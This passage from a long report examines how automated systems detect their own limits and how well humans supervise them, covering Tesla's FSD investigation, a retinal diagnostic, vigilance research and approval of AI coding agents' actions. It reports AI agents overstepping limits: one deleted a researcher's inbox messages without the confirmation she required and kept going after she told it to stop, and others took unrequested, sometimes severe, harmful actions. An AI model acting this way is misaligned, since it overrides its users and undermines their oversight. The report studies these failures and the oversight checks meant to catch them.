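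*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) presents a method for separating these problems, developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany. An uncertainty wrapper is separate software around a model, and it doesn't use the model's own confidence. It divides uncertainty into three parts: how often the model errs even with good inputs, how much poor input quality adds, and whether the system is being used in a setting it was tested for ("scope compliance").

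To build a wrapper for a traffic-sign reader, the developer first lists what might reduce input quality, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree then sorts the test images into groups with similar error rates, perhaps "daylight, dry" and "dark, heavy rain". For each group, the developer calculates a cautious upper limit on the error rate. If the reader made no mistakes in 300 daylight images, the developer can be 95% confident that its true error rate there is below about 1%. While the car is driving, the wrapper assigns each new image to a group and looks up that group's limit.

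The wrapper separately estimates scope compliance, the chance that the system is operating under the conditions it was tested for. If a sign reader was tested only on German signs, for example, the wrapper might use the car's location to check that it is still in Germany. Suppose it estimates a 1% chance of misreading a sign in Germany and a 95% chance that the car is there. If it counts every reading outside Germany as an error, the chance of a correct reading is at least 0.99 × 0.95, or 94%, so the stated uncertainty rises from 1% to 6%. A single confidence score would hide the source of the increase. With separate estimates, an engineer can see that the problem is the location rather than the image, and the car can respond accordingly.

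The wrapper's figures are only as good as its list of factors. If nobody listed low sun, the wrapper will put a sun-dazzled camera in the "daylight, dry" group and give it the best score. As with a simple rule, someone has to anticipate the condition and fit a sensor for it. The wrapper's main advantage over a rule is that it turns "it is raining" into an error rate, which a developer can compare with the rate the task can tolerate.

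### Declining to answer

An estimate of uncertainty is useful only if the system acts on it. In selective prediction, the system answers when it is confident enough and otherwise declines. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are informative, also lowers selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other.

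Suppose a diagnostic program makes 80 errors when it answers all 1,000 cases, for a coverage of 100% and a risk of 8%. With a threshold, it answers 800 cases and gets 16 wrong, for a coverage of 80% and a risk of 2%. The developer can truthfully advertise an error rate of 2%, but a doctor now has to handle the 200 difficult cases that remain, of which the program would have got 64 (32%) wrong.

Whether this helps depends on the doctor. If she gets 30 of the 200 wrong, the total falls from 80 errors to 46. If she gets 80 wrong, because the scans are poor or she has too little time, the total rises to 96, and the hospital would have done better letting the program answer everything. A risk-coverage curve for the program alone can't distinguish these outcomes.

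Learning to defer trains the system to take the person's accuracy into account. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposes a version in which the system learns from past decisions where the person does better than the model, and hands over those cases instead of simply the ones where the model is unsure. This aims to divide responsibility by ability, but the division depends on whoever supplied the past decisions. If a hospital trains the system on a senior radiologist's readings and a junior doctor then takes over at night, the system will keep handing over cases as if the senior radiologist were still reading them.

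Selective prediction can come with a guaranteed limit on errors. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method that finds a threshold to meet an error rate chosen by the user. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the classifier's top five guesses no more than 2% of the time, while still allowing the classifier to answer almost 60% of cases. The guarantee applies only if new images come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold, so it doesn't cover errors made after an undetected change in operating conditions.

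### Language models and tasks they cannot do

A language model has no list of conditions to check itself against, so the question is whether it can tell, before or during a task, that it is going to fail.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task, then compared the predictions with the results. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve from one to the next.

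The researchers also tested models on tasks with many steps, like those people give to AI agents. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through the steps. In another test, the models could decline tasks where failure was penalized. Their choices were roughly sensible given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted tasks they should have declined. Some models became more cautious after failures and made much better decisions, while others did not.

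This result is partly hopeful for a deployer, because consistent overconfidence can be corrected. If a model's answers given with 90% confidence are correct only 60% of the time on a firm's own documents, the firm can set its threshold accordingly. It would need a record of which tasks had failed, and the correction might not carry over to a different kind of document.

A question can also be impossible for anyone to answer, because it leaves out necessary information or rests on a false assumption. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected such questions from 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*. They found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at declining to answer them, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training is supposed to help most. A model that has learned to keep working until it reaches an answer will tend to give one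 even when it should decline.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. The paper suggests that tests state a required confidence and penalise errors to match. With a required confidence of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so answering would raise a model's expected score only if its chance of being right was above 90%. The developer's test therefore sets the model's trade-off between risk and coverage.

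These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may have improved. A deployer would have to test the specific model on the kind of task it will be used for, and include some tasks it should decline. Otherwise, a model that never declined anything would get full marks as long as it could do every task in the test.

### How many departures go unnoticed

A detector with a high detection rate can still miss many failures of its operating conditions when the system is heavily used. If a fleet of cars drives 10 million hours a year with its automation engaged, and a car leaves its operating conditions once every 1,000 hours on average, this will happen 10,000 times a year. A detector that catches 90% of these departures will miss 1,000. If it also raises one false alarm every 100 hours, it will raise 100,000 false alarms a year.

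The detector will then miss 1,000 departures a year across the fleet. It will also raise 100,000 false alarms and 9,000 correct ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. The developer could make the detector less sensitive. The table compares the original setting with a less sensitive one, also invented, that produces a tenth as many false alarms but catches only 70% of departures.

| | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
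|---|---|---|
| Departures detected | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Departures undetected | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| False alarms | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 8% | 41% |

The first setting leaves a third as many departures undetected as the second, but drivers may learn to ignore alerts that are nearly always wrong. Choosing between the settings requires evidence about drivers as well as about the detector.

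A single driver who uses the feature for 300 hours a year would have about three false alarms a year on the sensitive setting, a correct alert every three or four years, and an undetected departure about once in 33 years. That driver could reasonably conclude that the car always notices when something is wrong. Only the developer, or someone else with records from the whole fleet, can see the 1,000 undetected departures.

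Even the developer has trouble counting undetected departures, because the detector's log contains only the departures it detected. Counting the rest takes an independent source, such as weather records, an extra sensor on some test cars, or people who review recordings. Random sampling would be slow. On the sensitive setting there is one undetected departure per 10,000 hours, so reviewers might watch that many hours of driving to find one. They would do better to start with recordings from foggy mornings and low sun, though they would then miss kinds of departure they hadn't thought of.

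Testing the detector before release is similarly demanding. If it faces ten real departures and catches them all, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. It would have to catch 29 in a row to show a rate of at least 90%, which would take about 29,000 hours of driving at one departure per 1,000 hours. Staged tests with artificial fog or a lamp shining into the lens take far less time, but they cover only conditions that somebody thought to stage. For the most critical systems, where engineers typically require less than one failure in a billion demands, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing alone can't be enough. They also want a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present.

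### Tesla's degradation detection

The American investigation of Tesla's FSD is the most detailed public examination of whether a system's self-assessment works. Tesla introduced its "degradation detection system" in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its preliminary evaluation (PE24031) to an engineering analysis (EA26002) based on the nine crashes described earlier.

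Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in which, besides the late or missing alerts, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. We would expect these failures to occur together if the driving software and the software that detects degraded visibility depend on the same cameras, because the same loss of vision can hide both the vehicle ahead and the evidence that vision has been lost.

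The only fatal crash among the nine was on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla estimated that this update might have affected three of the crashes, which implies that it would have made no difference to the other six. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented the three. In its opening summary for the engineering analysis, NHTSA extends its concern to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and lists six more recent incidents to analyse.

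The nine crashes show that the software missed common conditions, but they can't give a detection rate because they exclude the occasions when it detected the glare and the driver took over safely. Tesla also described limitations in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The 3.2 million vehicles in the engineering analysis are those that may have the software, so the figure doesn't measure how often it fails.

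In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of what an outsider would need to calculate a rate. For two versions of the detection software, Tesla must supply the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and cases where the software correctly gave no alarm, along with the threshold that separates them. It must also give the number of training and test examples that contain fog, glare or airborne dust, and the distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sun. NHTSA also requests monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let readers compare the number of crashes with the miles driven.

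The request for conditions that the system "cannot recognize" is harder to satisfy. Tesla can list the failures it knows about from crashes and tests, but not those that neither it nor the software has noticed. Given Fang and colleagues' result, nobody should expect a proof that the list is complete. An incomplete list would still be valuable, since a driver who knew that the car did not recognise low sun could at least watch for it.

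Several of the questions concern the same trade-off as the table above. NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections, which can make a car brake for no reason, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real cases. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Fewer and quieter alerts make a car more pleasant to use every day, but the driver may get no warning, or miss it, on the rare day when one is needed. NHTSA has not concluded that this happened.

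The letter also compares the software's limits with what Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have told the public. The statements that Tesla must confirm or correct include Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he wrote in reply to a complaint about fog, rain and direct sunlight. Taken literally, this means the car can never be outside its operating conditions, so a degradation detector would have nothing to detect.

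In the letter, NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek (2026), a trade publication, interprets the request as being about Tesla's decision to remove radar. Radar doesn't fail in the same way as cameras in fog or glare, so a car with both can compare them, as the software copilot did with GPS, and treat disagreement as a sign of trouble. Tesla instead points to a newer way of processing the camera signal, "direct photon counting", which it told investors eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind it and a list of the cars that have it.

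The latest accounts describe the investigation as still open, including Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash in California on 13 October. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD in late November 2026, after all the crashes on NHTSA's lists, so those crashes can't show how well the new version detects poor visibility.

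Version 15 also removed a possible source of evidence, a short menu from which drivers who took over from FSD had to choose a reason (parking, navigation, critical or other). A "critical" takeover without any alert beforehand would be a good candidate for an undetected departure from the system's intended conditions. But Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners found the menu so irritating that they chose "critical" every time. Teslarati expects Tesla to work out the causes from its own data instead. That may well be more accurate than the drivers' answers, but it leaves Tesla as the only judge of what its detector missed.

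### A diagnostic that can refuse an image

The same problem arises with IDx-DR, a medical system that is able to stop. Now sold as LumineticsCore, it examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to work autonomously, without an eye specialist reading the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic take two photographs of each eye, and the system recommends either a referral or another test in a year.

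Before making a diagnosis, the system checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they aren't, it prompts the staff to take new ones, and the staff may use drops to widen the patient's pupils and try again. If the photographs are still inadequate, the system gives no diagnosis and the patient goes to a specialist.

In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system at ten primary care sites. An independent reading centre provided the correct diagnoses, using better images. The system could give a result for 819 of the 852 patients the centre had graded (96%). Of these patients, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the system identified 173 of them (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%).

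The system refused 33 patients and missed 25 who had the disease, and the two groups need different protection. Everyone involved knew about the 33, so a specialist could examine them. The 25 had photographs that passed the quality check, which measures whether a picture is good enough to read, and their wrong results looked like any others. Their safeguard is the next test in a year's time, which may be too late for some.

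The clinic must also check several operating conditions that the image check does not cover. The FDA authorised the system for adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and excluded several groups, including pregnant patients and people with persistent vision loss. A sharp photograph of a pregnant woman's retina would pass the quality check. Staff have to ask whether she is pregnant, and if they forget, the system will produce a diagnosis outside its operating conditions without detecting the error.

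The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, its founder, Michael Abràmoff, argues with Tobey and Char (2020) that a family doctor who uses the system may be unable to read a retinal image, so it would be wrong to hold her liable for a reading she could not have checked. They argue that the developer should be liable for the system's output when the clinic uses it properly and within its authorised purpose. Each party is then responsible for what it can observe, so the company answers for the reading and the image check, and the clinic answers for choosing a suitable patient.

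A carmaker could not simply copy this arrangement. A patient can sit still for a second photograph, and if the system gives no result, the patient sees a specialist instead. A car at 110 km/h travels about 30 metres every second while its software checks whether it can see, and it can only stop driving safely if it has a safe place to stop or a driver who is ready to take over. Conditions also stay the same during the diagnostic test, whereas a car can run into fog suddenly. Still, Digital Diagnostics published how often its system gives no result and how often the results it does give are wrong, while NHTSA has had to demand the equivalent figures for FSD.

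## Testing whether a person can supply the missing reliability

A supervisor must catch the departures a detector misses and respond to the ones it reports. A developer who relies on a supervisor assumes that people succeed at both often enough. Since the 1940s, researchers have tested this assumption much as they would test a detector, by presenting people with failures and counting how many they catch.

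### What a supervisor needs

Suppose a lorry has stopped in the fog and the car's driving feature hasn't detected it. To prevent a crash, the driver must be paying attention and must understand that the feature can't cope with fog. She needs a sign that something is wrong, either an alert or the sight of the lorry, and enough time to respond. She also needs the skill to brake or swerve without losing control, and the authority to override the car.

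If each of these six things were present on 95% of occasions, independently of the others, all six would be present on only 74%. They aren't independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a check on one of them, such as a camera that confirms her eyes are on the road, is weak evidence that she would stop the car.

People may not be able to tell when a system has reached its limits. Koopman points out that an ordinary driver can easily understand that a feature doesn't respond to traffic lights, but can't tell how worn lane markings must be before a camera can't detect them, or when heavy haze has become light fog. He argues that a car that stops at most red lights may be more dangerous than one that stops at none, because its driver can't predict when she will have to brake. He thinks the car should enforce any limit that is a matter of degree.

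A person can also have formal authority over an AI system but be unable to exercise it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm with her before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Why automation leaves people the tasks they do worst

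Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the classic explanation of why people struggle to supervise automation. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument starts with the designer, who automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

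Taking over requires skills that the automation has stopped the operator from practising. Experienced operators change a process smoothly, with a few well-timed actions, but their timing deteriorates without practice. An operator who has spent months watching may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, then be unable to tell whether the original fault or her own actions are the cause. Her knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often.

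She also lacks a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one. An operator who must act on an alarm immediately has only the information in front of her. She also needs more skill than usual, because she takes over when something has gone wrong.

People are bad at monitoring a display on which almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm could alert them, but someone would still have to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The problem is worse if the plant's owners installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. She can't check those decisions as they happen, so she can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same judgment that the computer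 was supposed to improve on.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. She also worried that early automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. The same could happen with drivers, since most people who supervise a driving feature today learned in cars without one.

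Her paper is mostly reasoning, with few measurements, and its reasoning applies better to some settings than others. A motorist who drives manually around town every day keeps more of her skill than a plant operator who takes over twice a year, but she may have only seconds to respond, while the operator has minutes. We need experiments to measure how large each effect is.

### Watching something that rarely goes wrong

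Wartime radar operators tended to miss targets late in a watch, and this problem led to the best-known early experiment. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) simulated the job by having participants watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours. The pointer moved one small step a second, and participants pressed a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour.

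Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work to support the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch such a display effectively for more than about half an hour. That claim is somewhat stronger than the figures support, since the participants still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. But the jumps came every two or three minutes on average, whereas the driver in the earlier example, who used her feature for 300 hours a year, would face an undetected departure about once in 33 years.

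People tend to monitor a system less closely when it usually works, which researchers call automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* with a simple flight simulation. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they were supposed to catch any faults it missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

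Participants in this experiment therefore became complacent only when they had other work to do. They put their effort into the tasks that visibly needed it, which is sensible until the automation fails. Koopman describes a similar problem for drivers. If a car stopped correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, hardly any driver would be ready to brake at the thousandth. If it missed half the signs, the driver would stay alert or switch the feature off.

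People can also make mistakes while paying full attention. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when the evidence points the other way. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group did so 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

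These results show that a radiologist catches far fewer of a program's errors when she sees its answer first. The common calculation of multiplying their separate error rates can therefore mislead a hospital about how often they will be wrong together. Suppose the program is wrong in 10% of cases and the radiologist working alone is wrong in 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 2% of cases. But if she corrects only 20% of the program's errors, as the least experienced radiologists did, 8% of cases will end with a wrong answer that both have accepted. Even at the most experienced group's rate, the figure is more than 5%.

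### Four and a half seconds

An attentive driver may still have too little time to react. At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 metres per second, so a stationary lorry first visible 150 metres ahead is 4.5 seconds away.

Braking uses up much of that time. The distance a car needs to stop is *v²/2a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs 69 metres. That leaves 81 metres, or 2.4 seconds, before the brakes must take hold. If the system needs a second to detect the lorry and sound an alert, a driver who relies on the alert has 1.4 seconds left. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the original 2.4 seconds falls to 1.2, including the time the system needs.

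Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments on how fast drivers respond, with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Take-over time ran from the alert, or the hazard's appearance, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The experiments gave 520 average times, one for each group of drivers in each condition, and the mean of these was 2.72 seconds. A driver who took that long to brake on the dry road would hit the lorry at about 46 km/h.

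The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Much of this spread reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. One of the fastest averages, 0.87 seconds, came from drivers who had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, while one of nearly 20 seconds came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. People with more time take longer because they check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. The average was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Our driver would stop about 6 metres short of the lorry if she took 2.25 seconds, but she would hit it if she took 0.2 seconds longer.

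In experiments that directly compared drivers who were holding a phone or another device with drivers who weren't, those holding one took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over, which is 44 metres at motorway speed. Drivers who had already been through one take-over were a second faster the next time. Alerts with a sound or vibration cut take-over time by about 1.4 seconds compared with visual alerts alone, though few studies tested this. Age made no consistent difference, possibly because older drivers took over promptly even when they didn't need to.

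Zhang and colleagues warn against using these averages to decide how much time is safe. The slowest drivers cause the collisions, and the standard deviation above measures differences between group averages, so it leaves out most of the variation between individual drivers. Groups with slower averages also tended to vary more. The averages look faster than they should because they usually exclude participants who never responded. Quick responses can also be unsafe, as several experiments found that drivers under time pressure braked or steered dangerously hard.

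Two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise did propose time limits. According to one, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, 10 seconds is adequate. At 120 km/h, a car travels 333 metres in 10 seconds, more than twice the distance at which our lorry becomes visible. An alert triggered by the lorry can't come that early, so the fog would have to trigger it. The supervisor then depends on the system to recognise its own limits, even though she is there partly because it doesn't always recognise them. According to NHTSA, Tesla's software sometimes gave its alert only immediately before the crash, too late for even the fastest drivers in these experiments to do much.

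### Approving the work of AI agents

A person who supervises an AI agent often has as much time as she likes. Many coding agents wait for permission before they run a command or change a file. If time were the main obstacle, people should be much better at supervising these agents than at supervising a car.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. To find out whether users are reviewing requests or approving them out of habit, someone has to insert a dangerous request and see whether they approve it.

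Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a motive to find poor human performance, because it published the result to support a product that replaces most of these requests with an automated check. Still, it would have had trouble getting a figure this low if people normally read what they approve.

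Developers' own accounts support this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same, so people who reviewed code carefully didn't reliably review the agent's actions as carefully. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal that an agent deleted a database or leaked a password.

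Developers who knew about the risks didn't report reviewing more closely either. 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action. These are correlations in a sample that doesn't represent all developers, so they don't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But the survey doesn't support the idea that warning people is enough to make them review actions closely.

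One explanation is fatigue. The other is that the request doesn't contain what the reviewer needs to know.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and people's files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative. The paper explains that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Even a user who reads the whole request won't know what she has allowed.

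Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what people want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a tool that turns the twentieth "yes" into a standing permission may be relying on an answer the user gave only because they were tired.

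Yan's experiment suggests that asking people for approval less often does not solve this. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately, while others first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions that participants blocked was 20 percentage points lower with rules than with separate approvals.

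The reason is that 114 of the 140 rules they chose told the agent to ask each time, which postponed the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people approved more when they saw fewer requests. It does show that cutting requests doesn't guarantee people will examine the rest more closely.

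### How many failures remain

We now add a driver to the invented fleet from the previous section. Its cars leave their operating conditions 10,000 times a year. On the sensitive setting, the detector reports 9,000 of these departures and misses 1,000. The driver has one success rate for responding to correct alerts and another, presumably much lower, for noticing a problem without an alert. The table shows how many departures nobody handles in time. Most of these wouldn't end in a crash, because the road is often clear.

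| Alerts handled in time | Undetected departures the driver catches | Failures after an alert | Failures without an alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| 95% | 50% | 450 | 500 | 950 |
| 90% | 20% | 900 | 800 | 1,700 |
| 80% | 10% | 1,800 | 900 | 2,700 |

Alerts are much more common than undetected departures, so a small decline in how people respond to them adds many failures. Even at a response rate of 90%, more failures occur after an alert than without one. A developer who worked only on the detector would overlook more than half of the remaining failures.

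The table also helps a developer choose between the two detector settings. The less sensitive setting missed 3,000 departures but raised a tenth as many false alarms. If drivers handled 95% of its 7,000 correct alerts and caught half of the departures it missed, 1,850 failures would remain. The sensitive setting leaves fewer failures unless its 100,000 false alarms push the drivers' response rate below 85%. A developer could run an experiment with drivers to find out whether that happens.

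If the developer improves the detector to catch 99% of departures and drivers behave as in the second row of the table, failures fall from 950 to 545. But drivers who almost never see the system miss anything have less reason to watch the road. If they handle 90% of alerts instead of 95%, and catch only 10% of undetected departures, there are 1,080 failures, more than before the improvement. The gain disappears once drivers handle fewer than about 91% of alerts.

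Attention will not necessarily fall this far. A better detector may also raise fewer false alarms, which could make people take its alerts more seriously. It would be a mistake to combine the new detector's measured reliability with the success rate drivers had when using the old one. The driver's success rate also has to be measured in the conditions where the cameras miss things. Fog that hides a lorry from the cameras hides it from her too, so her record in clear weather is a poor guide to how often she would catch what they miss.

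### Remedies, and what each leaves out

Many cars now track where the driver is looking. Koopman thinks this should develop into managing attention, so that the car alerts an inattentive driver, drives more cautiously until she recovers, and stops safely if she doesn't. He also lists ways drivers defeat the cameras, such as wearing sunglasses or holding a phone above the steering wheel.

Even an accurate reading of her gaze doesn't show whether she will act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put drivers on a test track in cars with highly reliable automation that they had to supervise. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%)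 crashed while looking at the object, expecting the car to deal with it. Attention monitoring addresses one of the six needs, but these drivers lacked another, an understanding that they had to act.

Practice seems to work better than explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded one second faster in their second take-over, and a car at motorway speed travels 33 metres in that time. But both take-overs happened in the same experiment, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit would last until a real emergency months later. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that was impractical, giving them a simulator. She added that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies instead of set responses.

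Parasuraman and colleagues found good support for limiting workload, as their participants noticed nearly every failure when they had no other task. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld devices wherever a take-over could be urgent. Both measures make the automation less useful to the person using it, since a driver who must do nothing but watch gains little over driving. Users of coding agents already lose some of the benefit to supervision. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% also rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

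Automatic fallback removes the person from decisions for which she has too little time. Bainbridge insisted that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. For the car in fog, a modest fallback would be to slow down. At 80 km/h the driver would have 5.4 seconds before she had to brake for the lorry, compared with 2.4 seconds at 120 km/h. The car has to recognise the fog to do this, so the fallback doesn't help with undetected departures unless something else, such as a weather service, lowers the speed limit.

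Anthropic tested an automated check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown to its testers. The check blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, an improvement of about half a percentage point. If these figures carried over to real work, having a person review each command would add almost nothing to the check, and commands that got past both, as 110 did in this test, would need some other protection, such as backups or restricted permissions.

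Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, so the manual group may have included riskier work.

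### Whether a better-designed task would be enough

A defender of human supervision can reply that most of these experiments gave people tasks that don't suit them. Someone who has to watch a dial for two hours, or answer her sixtieth request of the day, will do poorly, but she might do well at a more suitable task.

There is some evidence that people can review an agent's work carefully when they have something concrete to judge and judging it is their main task. Claude Code users who approve 97% of individual commands reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. This may be partly because plans are more often wrong, or because people have stronger opinions about them, but the users are evidently reading them. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets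 without close review.

This kind of redesign helps most where the work can pause and the important decisions are visible in advance, as in a good deal of office work and medicine but very little motorway driving. A person can't tell from a sensible plan to clear out old files that the agent will later choose the wrong folder, and a car can't show its driver a plan for driving through fog and wait for her answer.

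Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, accept that a human in the loop can provide effective control, but they require a deliberate design and a "substantive argument" that the system as built achieves that control. Otherwise, they warn, the person may be there only as a formality, in a process that was never designed to respect her judgment.

Public policy has often required human oversight without first establishing that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight when governments use algorithms. He found that the policies rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they can't, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's errors. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because the promise of oversight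 makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid answering for it.

In his review, Green proposes that an agency should have to justify its use of an algorithm and produce empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, then submit both to public review before adoption. This would move the burden of proof from the critics of a supervised system to the organisation that wants to use one. He doesn't propose to abolish oversight, and his review doesn't prove that it must fail.

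For a driving feature, such evidence would have to come from people meeting the problem for the first time, because drivers respond faster on a second attempt. Each driver could therefore supply only one result, and the results would have to include drivers who never responded. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of drivers stop in time, a developer would need 59 drivers in a row to succeed. At the crash rate that Victor and colleagues recorded, the first failure would come, on average, at about the fourth driver.

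## Comparing a supervisor's responsibility with the supervisor's influence

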